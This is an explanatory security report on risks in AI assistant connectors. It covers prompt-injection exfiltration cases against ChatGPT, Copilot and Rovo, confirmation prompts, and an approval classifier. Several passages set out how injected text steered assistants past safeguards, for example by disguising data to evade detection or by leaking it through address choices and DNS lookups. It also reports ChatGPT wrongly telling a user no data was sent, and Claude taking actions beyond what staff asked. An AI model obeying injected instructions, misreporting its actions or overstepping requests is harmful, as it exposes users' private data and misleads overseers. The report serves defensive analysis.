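Some connector tools use their own language model or other AI system. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* assessed all 7,517 tools in the 487 connectors then available for Claude. It judged that 189 connectors (about 39%) and 386 tools (about 5%) were highly likely to call a second AI service. Of those tools, 109 generate content, 85 search by meaning, and 81 summarise material or answer questions about it. These figures are estimates of what the tools probably do, not records of observed data transfers.

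Zoom's connector has a tool that lets Claude search meetings with queries in ordinary language. PromptArmor warns that Zoom may send the query to any of twelve outside companies that process data for its AI features. Those companies may keep the data longer than the user's employer has agreed to, or process it in another country. Zoom already holds the recordings, so the main new data it receives through the connector is the query. Claude writes the query from its context, which may also contain text from the user's mail or files.

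A second model also creates another place where prompt injection can succeed. Five of the 20 tools in Box's connector use Box AI, which reads documents to answer questions about them. If hostile text in a document misleads Box AI, Claude receives only the resulting answer, as the output of a tool the user approved. Neither Claude nor any screening software around it can examine the hostile text.

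Anthropic's current criteria exclude connectors that generate images, video or audio with AI, though they don't ban all connectors that use a second AI service. But PromptArmor's list includes Adobe's connector, which has a tool called Generative Expand. Either Anthropic made an exception or the criteria changed after PromptArmor's review.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do when a connector changes

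One remedy is to pin the approved version. The host application stores the reviewed definitions and shows the model only those until someone approves a replacement. To keep reviews current, Bharti recommends storing a hash of the reviewed text and reviewing the text again when the hash changes. Across the registry's 19,000 servers, this would require about 39 new reviews a day, compared with 2,700 if every server were checked weekly. Bharti would still run regular full checks to cover new servers.

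OpenAI used to pin every published connector to the version it had reviewed. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to one tool description hadn't reached ChatGPT. The reply explained that even this change needed a new version and another review. If that rule applied during PromptArmor's study, many of the changes the study counted in ChatGPT had passed a review by OpenAI, but not one by the companies using the connectors.

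OpenAI has since made routine updates easier. The table lists its current rules, from OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* and *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, alongside Anthropic's rules for developers.

| Type of connector | What happens when the developer changes it |
|---|---|
| Published in ChatGPT's directory | OpenAI scans the server daily. Changes that pass automated checks go live. If OpenAI holds a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps the old definition. New tools stay unavailable until approved. |
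| Custom server in a company's ChatGPT workspace | ChatGPT keeps the approved tools and inputs until an administrator reviews and publishes the update. |
| MCP server in Claude's directory | The developer changes the tools on the server without resubmitting it to Anthropic. |
| Plugin in Claude's directory | Anthropic scans the new files. If they fail, the directory keeps the last published version. |

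Anthropic therefore checks new versions of a plugin's files but lets a listed server's tools change freely. An older version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers more directly that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. Letting tools change freely means a developer can fix a faulty tool quickly, but a harmful change can reach users just as fast. Pinning, by contrast, can make calls fail when the live tool no longer matches the stored definition.

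OpenAI's procedure for holding updates applies to tools. It is less clear how the procedure treats changes to a published server's general instructions, and developers can't use the appeal process for such changes. For connectors under development, refreshing the app fetches new instructions along with new tools and descriptions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

Pinning a tool's definition also doesn't fix its behaviour. A reply in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* notes that under the earlier review system the list of tools was fixed, but every call still went to the developer's live server. A developer could start storing the data or switch to a different AI service behind the tool without changing the description, so the hash would stay the same. Detecting either change would require testing the running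 tool, and tests could miss behaviour that the developer turns on only for certain users.

Renewed consent works well for scopes, because the outside service enforces it. Companies that use Anthropic's managed authorization can also choose which scopes Claude may request for their employees. New tools within an existing scope need a separate control in the host application. ChatGPT administrators can enable all new actions for an app, only new read actions, or none, although some apps don't offer this choice. Allowing only new read actions prevents a connector from gaining new ways to change data, but Rehberger's 2023 attack used only reads. Defaults vary by plan. The Docs, Sheets and Slides actions in the Google Drive app start switched off for Enterprise and Edu customers and on for Business customers.

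On Claude Enterprise plans, administrators can allow, block or require approval for individual tools, or choose one setting for a whole connector. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, the connector-wide setting applies to every tool on the connector. A company that chose "Always allow" for a connector has therefore probably also allowed any tools added to it later. New custom roles start with "Needs approval", which is safer.

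Directory labels show how much review a connector has had, but not whether it has changed since. Anthropic has not reviewed "Custom" connectors, which users add themselves. It screens "Community" connectors automatically, and for "Verified" ones, reviewers also test that each tool works. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". The current wording is "quality and compatibility", and Anthropic adds that verification isn't a security audit and that the tools can change afterwards. The tool names on a connector's listing may also be out of date, because the developer updates them separately and a reviewer has to approve the edit.

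Bharti's own scanner shows how reviews become outdated. In July, 747 of the 18,543 verdicts it displayed referred to descriptions that servers no longer published. About half of these were wrong from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The scanner now marks a verdict as stale when the server's current description no longer matches the one reviewed. A directory could do the same with its labels.

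Administrators could also receive an alert when a connector changes. For custom servers, ChatGPT shows administrators what changed when they refresh the tool list, but OpenAI says it doesn't notify them that an app needs review. A pinned connector can therefore remain broken or lack an important fix until someone checks.

Alerts about every connector change would soon become a burden. At the average rate in PromptArmor's study, a company with 50 connectors would receive about three alerts a day. Alerts would be rare if they were limited to read-only connectors that gain write tools, since PromptArmor found 21 such cases across both directories in six weeks. But these limited alerts would have missed the change to Dropbox's connector, which could already write when it gained at least seven more write tools.

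## How data leave through a hijacked assistant, and what each patch closed

Alerts about new write tools would also miss data sent through channels that seem only to read. The host application opens a web page by sending a request to the page's server, and the address in that request can contain text. If hostile text makes the model put a private email into the address, whoever runs the server receives the email. The mail service has handled only an ordinary read request, and the assistant's only other action was to open a page.

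Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data from an assistant that meets all three conditions in Meta's Rule of Two: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outward channel (any route by which data can leave).

### What the three conditions cover

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, even if the attacker deceives the model completely. Without private data, the attacker has nothing to steal; without untrusted content, the attacker can't steer the assistant; and without an outward channel, the data never reach the attacker. The three together don't guarantee a theft, because the model must also follow the attacker's text, which newer models do less often.

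In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware hid instructions in an email. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode then collected an employee's name and address from the mailbox and sent them to Radware's server. The attack needed a user who had given Deep Research access to both Gmail and the web. Without web access, the email could still have misled the model into collecting the address, but the address would have ended up in a report to the user. It would then have stayed private only if displaying the report didn't send data anywhere, and displaying a reply in ChatGPT could once send data out.

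The first two conditions are also easy to misjudge. Private data include whatever the user has typed or uploaded, so an assistant with no connectors can still leak a medical question. Untrusted content can arrive in the user's message if the user pastes a prompt from a website or clicks a link that fills in the chat box. Checking one session at a time can miss instructions that the assistant stored in its memory during an earlier session.

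A hijacked assistant can do harm even without an outward channel. To delete a user's mail, an attacker has to get hostile text to the model, and the assistant needs a tool that deletes. An assistant connected with `gmail.modify`, for example, could move Anna's messages to the trash. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a subtler attack in which the researchers altered the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. A company that closes every outward channel therefore still has to restrict write actions.

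### Web addresses as a way out of ChatGPT

Since 2023, researchers have found at least five outward channels in ChatGPT. The first three all rely on requests to web addresses.

| Channel | Reported to OpenAI | Fixed | Published | What the fix removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in replies | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, in the web app | 2023 | Images whose addresses fail an automated check |
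| Data added to web addresses (ShadowLeak) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | ChatGPT's ability to alter web addresses |
| Choice among ready-made addresses (ZombieAgent) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Radware doesn't say |
| Name look-ups from the code runtime | No date given | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | The hidden path out of the runtime |
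| Shared internal package service | No date given | Before publication | 8 September 2026 | The service itself |

ChatGPT can include an image in a reply by giving its web address, and the user's browser fetches the image automatically. A hijacked model could leak part of the conversation by putting it into that address. Roman Samoilenko and Rehberger found this independently within days of each other in spring 2023. According to Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), OpenAI replied that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

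In December, OpenAI added a check after all. ChatGPT's web app now used an OpenAI service to check whether an image's address was safe before showing the image. Willison (2023) found this a bit odd, since OpenAI could have blocked images from outside sites. Nobody outside the company knew what criteria the check used. Rehberger's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, on Embrace The Red, reports a quick test in which 9 of 36 nearly identical addresses passed, for no reason he could see. OpenAI had built the check into the web app, so ChatGPT's iPhone app didn't have it yet. The security company Tenable (2025) later bypassed the check again, and OpenAI hadn't fixed the problem when Tenable published its advisory.

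The image check didn't help against ShadowLeak, because Deep Research opened web pages with a separate tool. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses this tool could open. The requests also came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its own network and laptops would have seen nothing unusual.

At first, the model refused plain requests to send an employee's details to an unknown address, and it looked up suspicious addresses instead of opening them. ChatGPT displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out what had stopped each attempt. They eventually got the model to disguise the data before sending them, so the layer that carried out the request no longer detected personal details. The final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

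OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Insurance Journal (2025) gives the September date as the date of the fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT could now open a web address only exactly as it had received it. This looks like a firm boundary, since an attacker who writes an address in advance can't include data they don't yet know. It is unclear whether program code enforced the rule or OpenAI had trained the model to follow it.

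OpenAI had restricted what an address could contain, but the model could still choose which addresses to open, and hostile text could influence that choice. ZombieAgent used this to get around the restriction without breaking it. An attacker can supply several addresses, and whoever runs the server learns something from which ones the model opens.

OpenAI had also tried to stop attacks from lasting beyond one chat. ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about the user between chats, and OpenAI blocked it in any chat that had already used a connector. But ChatGPT could still read from memory first and then use a connector in the same chat. Radware used a shared file to plant instructions in memory, and ChatGPT then leaked data from later chats too. In another version, the attack collected email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same hostile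 message to each address.

Bugcrowd, the platform that passes such reports to OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI's fix came 81 days after the first report.

### Exits from the code runtime

ChatGPT can also write programs and run them in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI had closed off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could still leave through domain name lookups. To look up a name such as example.com, the container sends it to outside servers that translate it into a numerical address, and the name can carry data out with it.

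Check Point demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure with their own instructions and share with others. This one acted as a personal doctor. When a test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the researchers' server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. ChatGPT normally asks before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but it showed no prompt here. When the user asked whether any data had been sent, ChatGPT said no.

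According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it didn't identify the look-ups as a transfer it should resist. A model trained to refuse suspicious transfers would fail in the same way if it also wrongly treated its container as sealed. An attacker could also use the path in the other direction, to send commands that the container ran directly without going through the model.

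OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem when Check Point reported it. Check Point doesn't say when that was, so it is unknown how long the fix took.

The second flaw in the runtime involved an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI provided so that programs could get the extra packages they often need without internet access. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they could all attach notes to packages in the store. Check Point Research reported in September 2026 that any container could read notes left by another.

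An attacker could use these notes to send tasks to a victim's session and collect the results. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to start the attack: the victim pastes a malicious prompt, opens a shared conversation that contains one, or uses a custom GPT with one hidden in its configuration. After that, a single ordinary message from the victim was enough to make ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task while answering the message. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* covers a demonstration in which ChatGPT retrieved email from the victim's Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's ChatGPT session.

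The stolen mail ended up in a stranger's account without having to reach a server outside OpenAI, so anyone who counted only internet connections as outward channels would have judged these containers safe. The victim's only possible clue was a label beside the reply, which ChatGPT logged only after it had read the mail, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026).

OpenAI took the store out of service before Check Point finished its report. This fix is more complete than the image check, which had to classify every address and sometimes got one wrong. A similar channel could still exist in another component shared by all containers.

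### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Atlassian Rovo

When researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant already screened incoming text for prompt injection, removed outside links from its replies, and could load images only from approved domains. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains how a single email defeated all three defences. The email's text got past the screening, and its links took a form that Copilot didn't remove. The image request then went to an approved Microsoft Teams domain, where the service fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

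The Teams service acted as a confused deputy. Copilot had no permission to contact the attacker's server, but Teams did, and it made the request on Copilot's behalf. A list of approved destinations therefore protects data only if none of the services on it forward requests elsewhere.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and published it on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers between those dates (in May, according to Information Security Buzz), so customers had nothing to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

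EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim didn't have to open a link or a file. Such attacks can still depend on something the victim does. In the zero-click version of ZombieAgent, for example, the user had to ask ChatGPT for something involving Gmail.

In August 2026, two security companies published attacks on Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian. Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents.

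| | PromptArmor's finding | RovoBlast, found by Varonis |
|---|---|---|
| How the hostile text arrives | In a file that the user uploads | In a link that fills in Rovo's chat box |
| How the data leave | Through a tool that opens web addresses | Through a request for an image or web page |
| Reported to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Published | 5 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Status on 8 August 2026 | No confirmed fix | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |

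PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo suggests updates to the tickets but also opens a URL that contains the text of tickets and Confluence pages. The attack worked even when the organisation had switched off web search. Doing so stopped Rovo from searching but left the tool that opens search results, so an administrator could reasonably have believed the third condition was missing. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that only PromptArmor has reported this bypass.

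RovoBlast began when a signed-in user clicked a link. Rovo treated the text in the link as the user's own question and acted on it. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that the data could leave through Rovo's research agent, which browses websites by itself. Varonis had found the same weakness in Microsoft Copilot in January. Zenity's attack on ChatGPT's agent builder also started with a link that carried instructions.

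Atlassian took 246 days to fix RovoBlast. Links can no longer insert a prompt that Rovo runs automatically, according to loacker's disclosure, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*. The disclosure doesn't mention any change to the way the data left. Four weeks later, PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable to data theft by a similar route. The fix may therefore have left that route open to anyone who could get text to Rovo by other means, such as a customer's support ticket, although neither disclosure establishes whether it did.

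Administrators can block Rovo for individual Atlassian apps. But if a site has several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as one of them still allows Rovo.

### Whether closing routes is enough

By June 2025, Willison had listed 14 cases since April 2023 of data leaks through hijacked assistants, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data had taken. However, OpenAI took about eight months to act on leaks through images in ChatGPT's replies.

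Blocking one way for data to leave doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the model may follow instructions in content it reads. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent show this most directly. Both attacks could begin with an email to a ChatGPT user who had connected Gmail. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled web addresses between the two reports, but an email could still take control of the assistant, so the researchers needed only a different way to get the data out.

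But these findings are a biased sample of what patches achieve. Researchers publish the bypasses they find, but rarely the attacks that a patch stopped. Radware and Check Point also sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about the remaining gaps. None of the earlier patches was sufficient, but we can't tell from these findings how many thefts they prevented.

Leaving fewer channels for sending data out, and limiting how much each can carry, also makes data theft harder. Radware accepts that restrictions on image addresses "significantly constrain" where an attacker can send data. Rehberger noted in 2023 that leaking small pieces through many requests was slow, and easier for the user and OpenAI to notice.

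Restricting which addresses a model can request slows the theft of long texts but does little to protect short secrets. A choice among k addresses reveals at most log₂ k bits, so each request to one of 32 addresses reveals at most 5 bits. At 5 bits per character, a 2,000-character email would take about 2,000 requests to leak, whereas an unrestricted address could carry much of it in one. OpenAI would have many chances to notice and stop the leak. But a six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits and could leak in four requests. A limit of ten requests per task would stop the attacker from copying the email but not the code.

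Rehberger similarly suggested in 2023 limiting the number of images in each reply. Such limits protect large collections of documents much better than they protect passwords and codes, which are among the most valuable things in a mailbox.

New features can also undo the gain by adding ways for data to leave. The image check dates from 2023 and didn't cover the browsing tool in Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025. Rehberger had already observed that the risk grew with each release, as OpenAI added plugins, browsing and a code runtime. Once a researcher publishes a working bypass, attackers can copy it until the vendor releases a fix.

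The value of blocking the routes by which data can leave therefore depends largely on whether a vendor can find them all. OpenAI could have blocked outside images completely because it knew exactly where ChatGPT displayed them. The code runtime was harder to secure, since OpenAI had blocked direct connections there but overlooked a supporting service. Blocking whole classes of connection at once, as OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode does, helps because fewer requests then have to be judged individually.

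Vendors can't close some exits without removing a feature that people use. In a June 2025 case, an MCP server for Atlassian's products could read private data, take in issues that outsiders had filed, and post replies that those outsiders could see. Willison found it hard to see what Atlassian could fix, because he considers any MCP server that combines these three abilities insecure by design. He recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker might see. Vendors have even less control when users combine connectors from different companies, because one connector may bring in the hostile text and another may send the data out.

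### Demonstrations and real thefts

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here, and their reports name no victims of real attacks. Radware saw no evidence that anyone had exploited ShadowLeak, according to Insurance Journal. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that there was no evidence of malicious use of the path out of ChatGPT's code runtime. Neither disclosure about Rovo mentions malicious use.

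One public record contradicts this for ZombieAgent. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. According to its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, "incidents of data theft had already occurred" when OpenAI fixed the flaw. That summary is labelled "AI generated", as is the explanation below it, where the harm is classed as real because "data exfiltration has occurred".

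Radware's own account doesn't support the claim. It describes the researchers' demonstrations and their exchanges with Bugcrowd, and mentions no attack by anyone else. The software that wrote the entry most likely misclassified a successful demonstration as a theft. The monitor's earlier entry on ShadowLeak, OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), says only that the flaw "could have" led to harm, although Radware's evidence was of the same kind in both cases. ZombieAgent therefore doesn't belong in a count of real thefts drawn from the monitor.

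Someone may have misused the shared package service outside Check Point's tests. According to medianet, Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. The article doesn't report that anyone used the service to read another ChatGPT user's mail.

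Statements that nobody has seen an attack also differ in how strong they are as evidence. In ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, the requests left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the victim's employer nor Radware could have observed a real theft there, and OpenAI is in the best position to search for one. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no customers harmed by EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Radware's about ShadowLeak, because Microsoft runs Copilot and can examine its own records.

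## Asking the user to confirm

Willison's advice on the Atlassian server was to have a person approve any reply that an attacker might see. A confirmation works this way: the host application shows the user an action and waits for approval before carrying it out. Hostile text may deceive the model, but it still has to get past the user. This protects the user only if the confirmation meets four conditions:

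- It shows the action that the host application will execute, with the real arguments.
- The question and the answer pass through a channel that the model can't fake.
- It comes before the action has any effect.
- It reaches someone who can judge whether the action is right.

### How a confirmation can fail

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a supplier the agenda for a meeting. A card appears with the supplier's address and the question "Send this email?" The user reads the card carefully, sees that the address is correct, and clicks "Allow". But hostile text in the supplier's last message has led the model to attach a rival supplier's confidential quote. The card doesn't mention attachments, so the user unknowingly approves the leak.

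Program code should build the confirmation card from the tool call, because a summary written by the model can leave out whatever the attacker wants hidden. The code must then execute exactly that call. If the model can change an argument after the user clicks, the call that runs may not be the one the user approved. But few people will read a card that shows the whole call if it contains a 3,000-word message.

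Products differ in how much of a proposed action they show the user. For plugins in Copilot agents, Microsoft displays the data that a call would send. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card with the app and the proposed action, which may or may not include every argument. Cowork, the part of Claude that handles longer tasks, can operate the user's computer. When it does, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude asks before it accesses each application, but clicks and types there without the permission checks that apply to other tools. A user who gives it access to a mail program may therefore have approved any email it sends with it.

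A model can ask for approval in the chat, but a button that sends the click straight to the host application's code is safer. A "yes" typed in the chat is just more text in the context, and a document could falsely claim that the user has already agreed. In tests by Siu and colleagues, some models acted on false grants of permission in documents. Zapier went further than a button in 2023 by making users prove who they were. Approval outside the chat can also fail. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, Manifold Security showed in July 2026 that an attacker could forge a user's approval in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.

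The user has to be asked before the action happens, so a notice that appears afterwards is not enough, such as the label that ChatGPT logged only after it had read the victim's Gmail. The request also has to come at the right step. When someone in a shared channel asks Claude for something that requires their own connectors, Anthropic lets them review the results before Claude posts them. If they only approved the search at the start, they wouldn't yet know what it would find or whether colleagues should see it.

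In that channel, Claude asks the person whose connectors it will use, who is more likely than a colleague to know what the account contains. Unattended tasks make it harder to reach anyone. ChatGPT can start a task when an email arrives, and the task pauses if an action needs approval. The person who eventually answers may have forgotten what the task was for. In the Azure DevOps attack, the reviewer would have had to notice that a comment on one project contained text from another project's wiki.

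### Settings in Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main choices | Always allow, Needs approval, Blocked | Always ask, Allow read actions, Allow low-risk actions, Allow all actions | Write tools start at "Needs approval"; the user can choose "Always allow" |
| Who reviews a write action by default | An automated check in new sessions of most apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | ChatGPT approves low-risk actions; others may need the user's approval, or ChatGPT may deny them | The user |
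| What administrators can do | Allow, require approval for, or block individual tools or categories | Switch read and write actions on or off, and choose when ChatGPT asks | Switch connectors off |

Claude may not take an action set to "Blocked", and ChatGPT may not take a disabled action, even if the user would approve it. The other settings determine only whether somebody reviews the action first. Anthropic doesn't let individual users override an organisation's restrictions, and if a member's role has its own limits, Claude applies the stricter of the two.

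An administrator who wants a person to approve actions has to check the mode as well as the connector's setting. Hartherz's *Claude*, a short guide to read-only connectors, warns that "Needs approval" implies permission when auto mode is on, because the automated check can give the approval. When a connector is set to "Always allow", auto mode approves reads but leaves writes and deletions to Claude's judgement, according to a table in the training unit *2.2 Modes and Governance*. For permanent file deletion in Cowork, Claude asks the user in every mode, including "Skip all approvals".

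ChatGPT's default setting is "Allow low-risk actions", so the software has to classify an action's risk to determine whether to ask the user. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, editing a file, changing sharing settings and making a purchase. The standard selectors for a whole account or workspace don't offer "Allow all actions", though an individual app may. These settings don't apply to workspace agents.

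The most recent change is Microsoft's, which lets Copilot create, update and delete data through "federated" connectors whose publishers offer tools for this. These connectors fetch live data from outside services through MCP. In April 2026, Microsoft described them as read-only, and its submission rules allowed only search and fetch tools, each labelled read-only. Sources give different dates for the change because it came in stages. Heil (2026), in *Copilot Cowork Governance*, puts the start of the rollout in early October. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announced general availability in Copilot Chat and Copilot Cowork on 9 November. The entry in Microsoft's release notes is dated 1 December.

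Copilot asks before each change unless the user picks "Always allow" for that tool, according to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* advises administrators to open each federated connector and check what it may do. This is sensible because a company that approved one of these connectors in spring approved read-only access.

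A user who clicks "Always allow" after seeing a harmless update to one record also grants permission for later updates to other records, with contents they haven't seen. The three remaining conditions no longer matter for those later calls, because the user isn't asked to confirm them. Claude's browser assistant offers a similar choice between allowing one action and allowing all future actions on a site, though Anthropic requires approval for every action on some sites. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

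Developers can also decide when a confirmation appears. In Copilot agents, for example, a plugin's developer can change the default for individual operations. This is useful when a harmless operation would otherwise ask for confirmation, but it leaves part of the user's protection to the company whose plugin the user may be trying to check.

### Why reads usually go unconfirmed

To summarise Anna's mail, a model might run one search and open eight threads. If it asked before each read, the user would see nine prompts for one summary, each for something they had more or less just requested. Reading also changes nothing in the mailbox. Microsoft reduced the number of prompts for Copilot's read actions in April 2026, citing users' focus and reduced friction.

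When a system asks the user to confirm only write actions, hostile text and private data can both enter the context before anyone sees a confirmation prompt. The prompt can then interrupt only the last of the three conditions for data theft, the outward channel. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives an example with two common connectors, Zendesk and Confluence. A customer files a Zendesk support ticket that contains hostile text. The model reads a confidential article in Confluence and posts it as a reply to the ticket.

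If only write actions need approval, the user sees one approval card, for a reply to a customer who is expecting one. The user can stop the theft only if the card shows the text of the reply and they recognise it as confidential, which a support worker who has never read the article may not do. Asking for approval before the assistant opened Confluence might have worked better, because answering a question about a customer's ticket may not require internal documents.

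Some actions that can send data out count as reads, so they produce no confirmation card. PromptArmor points out that a search or look-up tool sends its query to an outside company, so the query can carry private data even if the search returns nothing useful. With Copilot agents, once a user has allowed a plugin, Copilot stops asking about GET requests, the web's standard way of fetching data. But a GET request can carry data in its address, as the requests in ShadowLeak did. The danger is usually smaller with a plugin, because its requests go to its own server rather than to an address the attacker chooses.

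The split between reads and writes also relies on developers' labels. PromptArmor notes that some email connectors advertised as read-only can download attachments to the user's computer so that the model can parse them, and a malicious attachment might exploit a flaw in the parser. A better test for whether to ask would be where a call's data goes and who can see it there. A web search containing a sentence from the user's mailbox would then require confirmation, but a search of the mailbox itself still wouldn't.

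ChatGPT's "Always ask" covers reads too, for anyone willing to put up with it. Most people would probably soon stop reading the cards.

### What approval rates show

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These approval rates don't measure how many users read the prompts.

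We can learn almost nothing from the overall approval rate about how often people approve dangerous actions, which is what matters. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejects only those prompts will approve 99.9% of all prompts, and a user who never reads them will approve 100%. The observed 97% is lower than either, presumably because people also reject actions they consider harmless but unhelpful.

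*Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows how a user can have good reason to approve every request. The poster uses ChatGPT to maintain a list of software tasks in Notion, and approves every change to a task's status or estimate because they wanted each one. They ask for standing approvals narrower than "Always allow" for a whole tool, such as approval for a specific action, for selected databases, or for the next 30 minutes.

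Anthropic also compares how often users reject individual prompts (3%) with how often they reject Claude's plans for a task (39%). This suggests that people read when the question seems worth their time. However, a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run unprompted. Among all these users, 5% had a rule covering every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Frequent prompts can leave users less safe than rarer ones would if they drive users to turn off all prompts.

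The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

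The overall figure could reflect a lack of expertise as well as inattention, but people don't lose expertise over an afternoon, so the decline is better evidence of fatigue. Some of the decline could still come from selection, if the people who got through 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest. The testers may also have been careless because they were protecting a test environment, not their own code, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Shell commands are harder to read than a card that says an assistant wants to email a stranger, and nobody has shown that people would miss 86% of such cards.

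### Letting a classifier approve

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here actions to allow and actions to block. Anthropic made its classifier, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI's desktop app has a comparable reviewer, "Auto-review", which OpenAI warns can make mistakes.

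In the design that Anthropic published, reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead without review. Other actions, including calls to outside tools, go through these steps:

1. The classifier receives the user's messages and the model's tool calls. The host application removes the model's own explanations, so the model can't argue for its action, and the results of earlier calls, so hostile text in an email never reaches the classifier directly.
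2. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the model looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

Separate software screens incoming content and warns the model about text that looks like an attack.

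The classifier therefore meets the conditions on timing and real arguments better than many cards do. It reads every argument of every call it reviews, and it checks the last call it reviews in a session as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and let 116 through. People let 910 through, nearly eight times as many.

The same data give little support for combining the classifier with user confirmation. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Asking a tired user about every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

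Anthropic has published several other error rates, and they differ because the tests do.

| Test of the classifier | Errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% missed |

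The first three rows come from the earlier article and the last from August, so they don't all describe the same version. The 17% deserves the most weight because it concerns things Claude really tried to do, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has asked for work on a pull request but hasn't approved overwriting its history.

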